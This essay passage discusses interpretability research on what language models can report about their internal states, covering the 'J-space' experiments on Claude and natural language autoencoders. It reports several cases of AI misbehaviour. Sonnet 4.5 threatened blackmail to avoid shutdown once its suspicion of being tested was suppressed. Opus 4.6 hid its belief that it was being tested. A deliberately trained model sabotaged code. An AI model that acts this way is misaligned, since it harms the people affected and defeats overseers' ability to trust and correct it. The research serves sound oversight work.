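Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave a reason for a choice that couldn't fully explain it. They told the model to imagine being Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000. It preferred Flora, who is very attractive and earns $70,000, to Veronica, who looks average and earns $90,000. When it imagined being Kate, who has the same looks and income as Peter, it preferred the average-looking man with the higher salary. Asked to justify this, it said that someone attractive and financially stable might value compatibility and long-term stability, but it didn't mention that Kate was a woman.

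Everything the model said about Kate was equally true of Peter, so its explanation doesn't show why the choice changed. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave a similar explanation when they cited quality as the reason for choosing between identical stockings. The model's report may still be accurate, because Kate's sex may have made stability seem more important, and stability may then have decided the choice. The judge with the two CVs could make the same kind of mistake about a candidate's experience.

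### What a model can report about its own workings

Researchers can test a model more directly than they can test the judge, because they can change its internal states and see whether its reports change too. In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported evidence in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that language models can introspect on their internal states. Its later work is more detailed.

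A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents a way to translate part of this activity into words. The researchers measured how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer, now or later in the text, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. The score for each word the model might say is then, before a last conversion into probabilities,

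word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here *h* is the activity at the chosen layer, *J* is its average effect on the final layer, norm rescales the result, and *W* converts it into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. Because *J* is an average, the highest scores go to words that the activity makes the model more likely to say in many contexts, whether or not it is about to say them now. The researchers call the activity patterns behind these words the J-space.

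In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, and the pattern for "soccer" appeared in the J-space before Claude answered. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In another test, they inserted the pattern for "lightning" and asked Claude whether it noticed an unusual thought, and it reported lightning.

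These two results are less surprising than they sound. The researchers had chosen the patterns for their power to make Claude say particular words, so inserting "lightning" should make "lightning" a likely answer. Other experiments avoid this problem. Claude normally answers eight when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered six, although they had not inserted a number. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency. So Claude used the same patterns for reasoning and for reports.

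The J-space accounted for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When it was deleted, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but could hardly do any multi-step reasoning.

Another experiment separates what Claude can use from what it can report. The researchers showed it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in perfect Spanish. Information about the language was guiding its writing while its report was wrong. This is the clearest example of unconscious processing in the thin sense, and it resembles how English speakers order adjectives by a rule they can't state. Knowing how to continue in Spanish is a skill, though, and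 nothing in the experiment suggests that a part of Claude wanted to write in Spanish.

The comparison with people comes from global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene, who ran the hidden-number experiment, and Naccache note several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. One difference is that a brain shares information by sending signals round in loops, while Claude does so in a single pass through its layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* says it is premature to call the reportable route conscious, and Anthropic says its results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

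### Reading what a model doesn't say

A model could report the patterns in its J-space, so finding one it hasn't mentioned suggests that it left something unsaid, not that it lacked access to it. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an email assistant in a staged scenario, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail. But the words "fake" and "fictional" were in its J-space before it wrote anything, and when the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour had apparently depended partly on suspecting a test. This conclusion assumes that the editing removed the suspicion without damaging the model's judgement in other ways.

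*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another method, which produces whole sentences instead of single words. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. When they used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which it apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They had to check these cases by other means because a description can help with reconstruction and still be misleading. Anthropic points out that nobody knows in advance what the activity means, so nobody can check a description against the truth.

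Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the word-reading method that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, mainly by discarding noisy data. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, an outside researcher accepts the paper's main claims and expects the original method to be useful but limited. The method is good for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour, which investigators then have to test.

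Developers need such tools more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team has therefore shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that can help within 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. After a model misbehaves, investigators often need to know what it was "thinking" when it acted, and these tools can help them find out.

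### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Gu and colleagues could ask GPT-4.1 to choose between two candidates, then start a new conversation and ask again with the sexes reversed. Nobody can do this with the judge, because he would remember his first choice. Researchers can also change one pattern and leave the rest alone, so they depend much less than psychologists do on asking the right question afterwards.

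Armstrong and Mindermann argued that reading a poker player's mind could reveal her motive only if somebody had labelled its parts. The J-space provides labels of a kind, but it doesn't mark which of them are goals. "Blackmail" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's J-space while the model was reading about the affair, but the model didn't blackmail anyone. People also think about murder when they read crime novels, without wanting to commit it. Before treating a pattern as a goal, we would want to see it shape plans in many settings and see those plans change when we removed it.

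A deeper difference is that training also produces the speaker. A language model first learns to predict text of every kind, and further training then turns it into an assistant with a name and a manner. Anthropic tested a model before and after this further training on a message from someone who had unknowingly taken a dangerous dose of medicine. Before it, "dangerous" appeared in the J-space only when the model began its reply, but afterwards the word appeared while the model was still reading. The further training apparently gave the model a point of view from which to react.

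According to the Cynic's Theory, the drinker hides his real wants behind respectable ones. A model has no such earlier self to hide, because before further training the predictor can continue the words of a saint or a swindler equally well. The model can still have tendencies that conflict with its statements. But training produced both, so it would be arbitrary to call one of them the real model just because it is deeper.

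Training can also bring stated and revealed preferences closer together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, although the researchers had never trained the behaviour itself. Deleting the new patterns from its J-space largely undid the improvement. So training what a model says can change what it does, at least when the behaviour depends on patterns it can report. Such training might not affect a habit that doesn't depend on those patterns, like Claude's Spanish, in which case the model would describe its principles correctly but keep breaking them.

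If a model says it shares its designers' values, that is weak evidence that it has corresponding goals. Training directly rewards it for saying so, and it may choose differently when it faces a concrete case, writes a longer answer or carries out a task. Good behaviour is stronger evidence, but less so if the model suspects it is being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

Anthropic's researchers also examined a model that colleagues had deliberately trained in a way that led it to sabotage code. On ordinary requests, its code could look unremarkable while its J-space contained "secretly", "fraud" and "fake". The researchers knew what to look for because their colleagues had created the problem. In an unfamiliar model, "fake" might mean that the model was planning a deception or, as with Sonnet 4.5, that it had noticed one. A developer who found the word could suppress the corresponding pattern and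 see whether the code became safer or the model stopped treating the request as a test.
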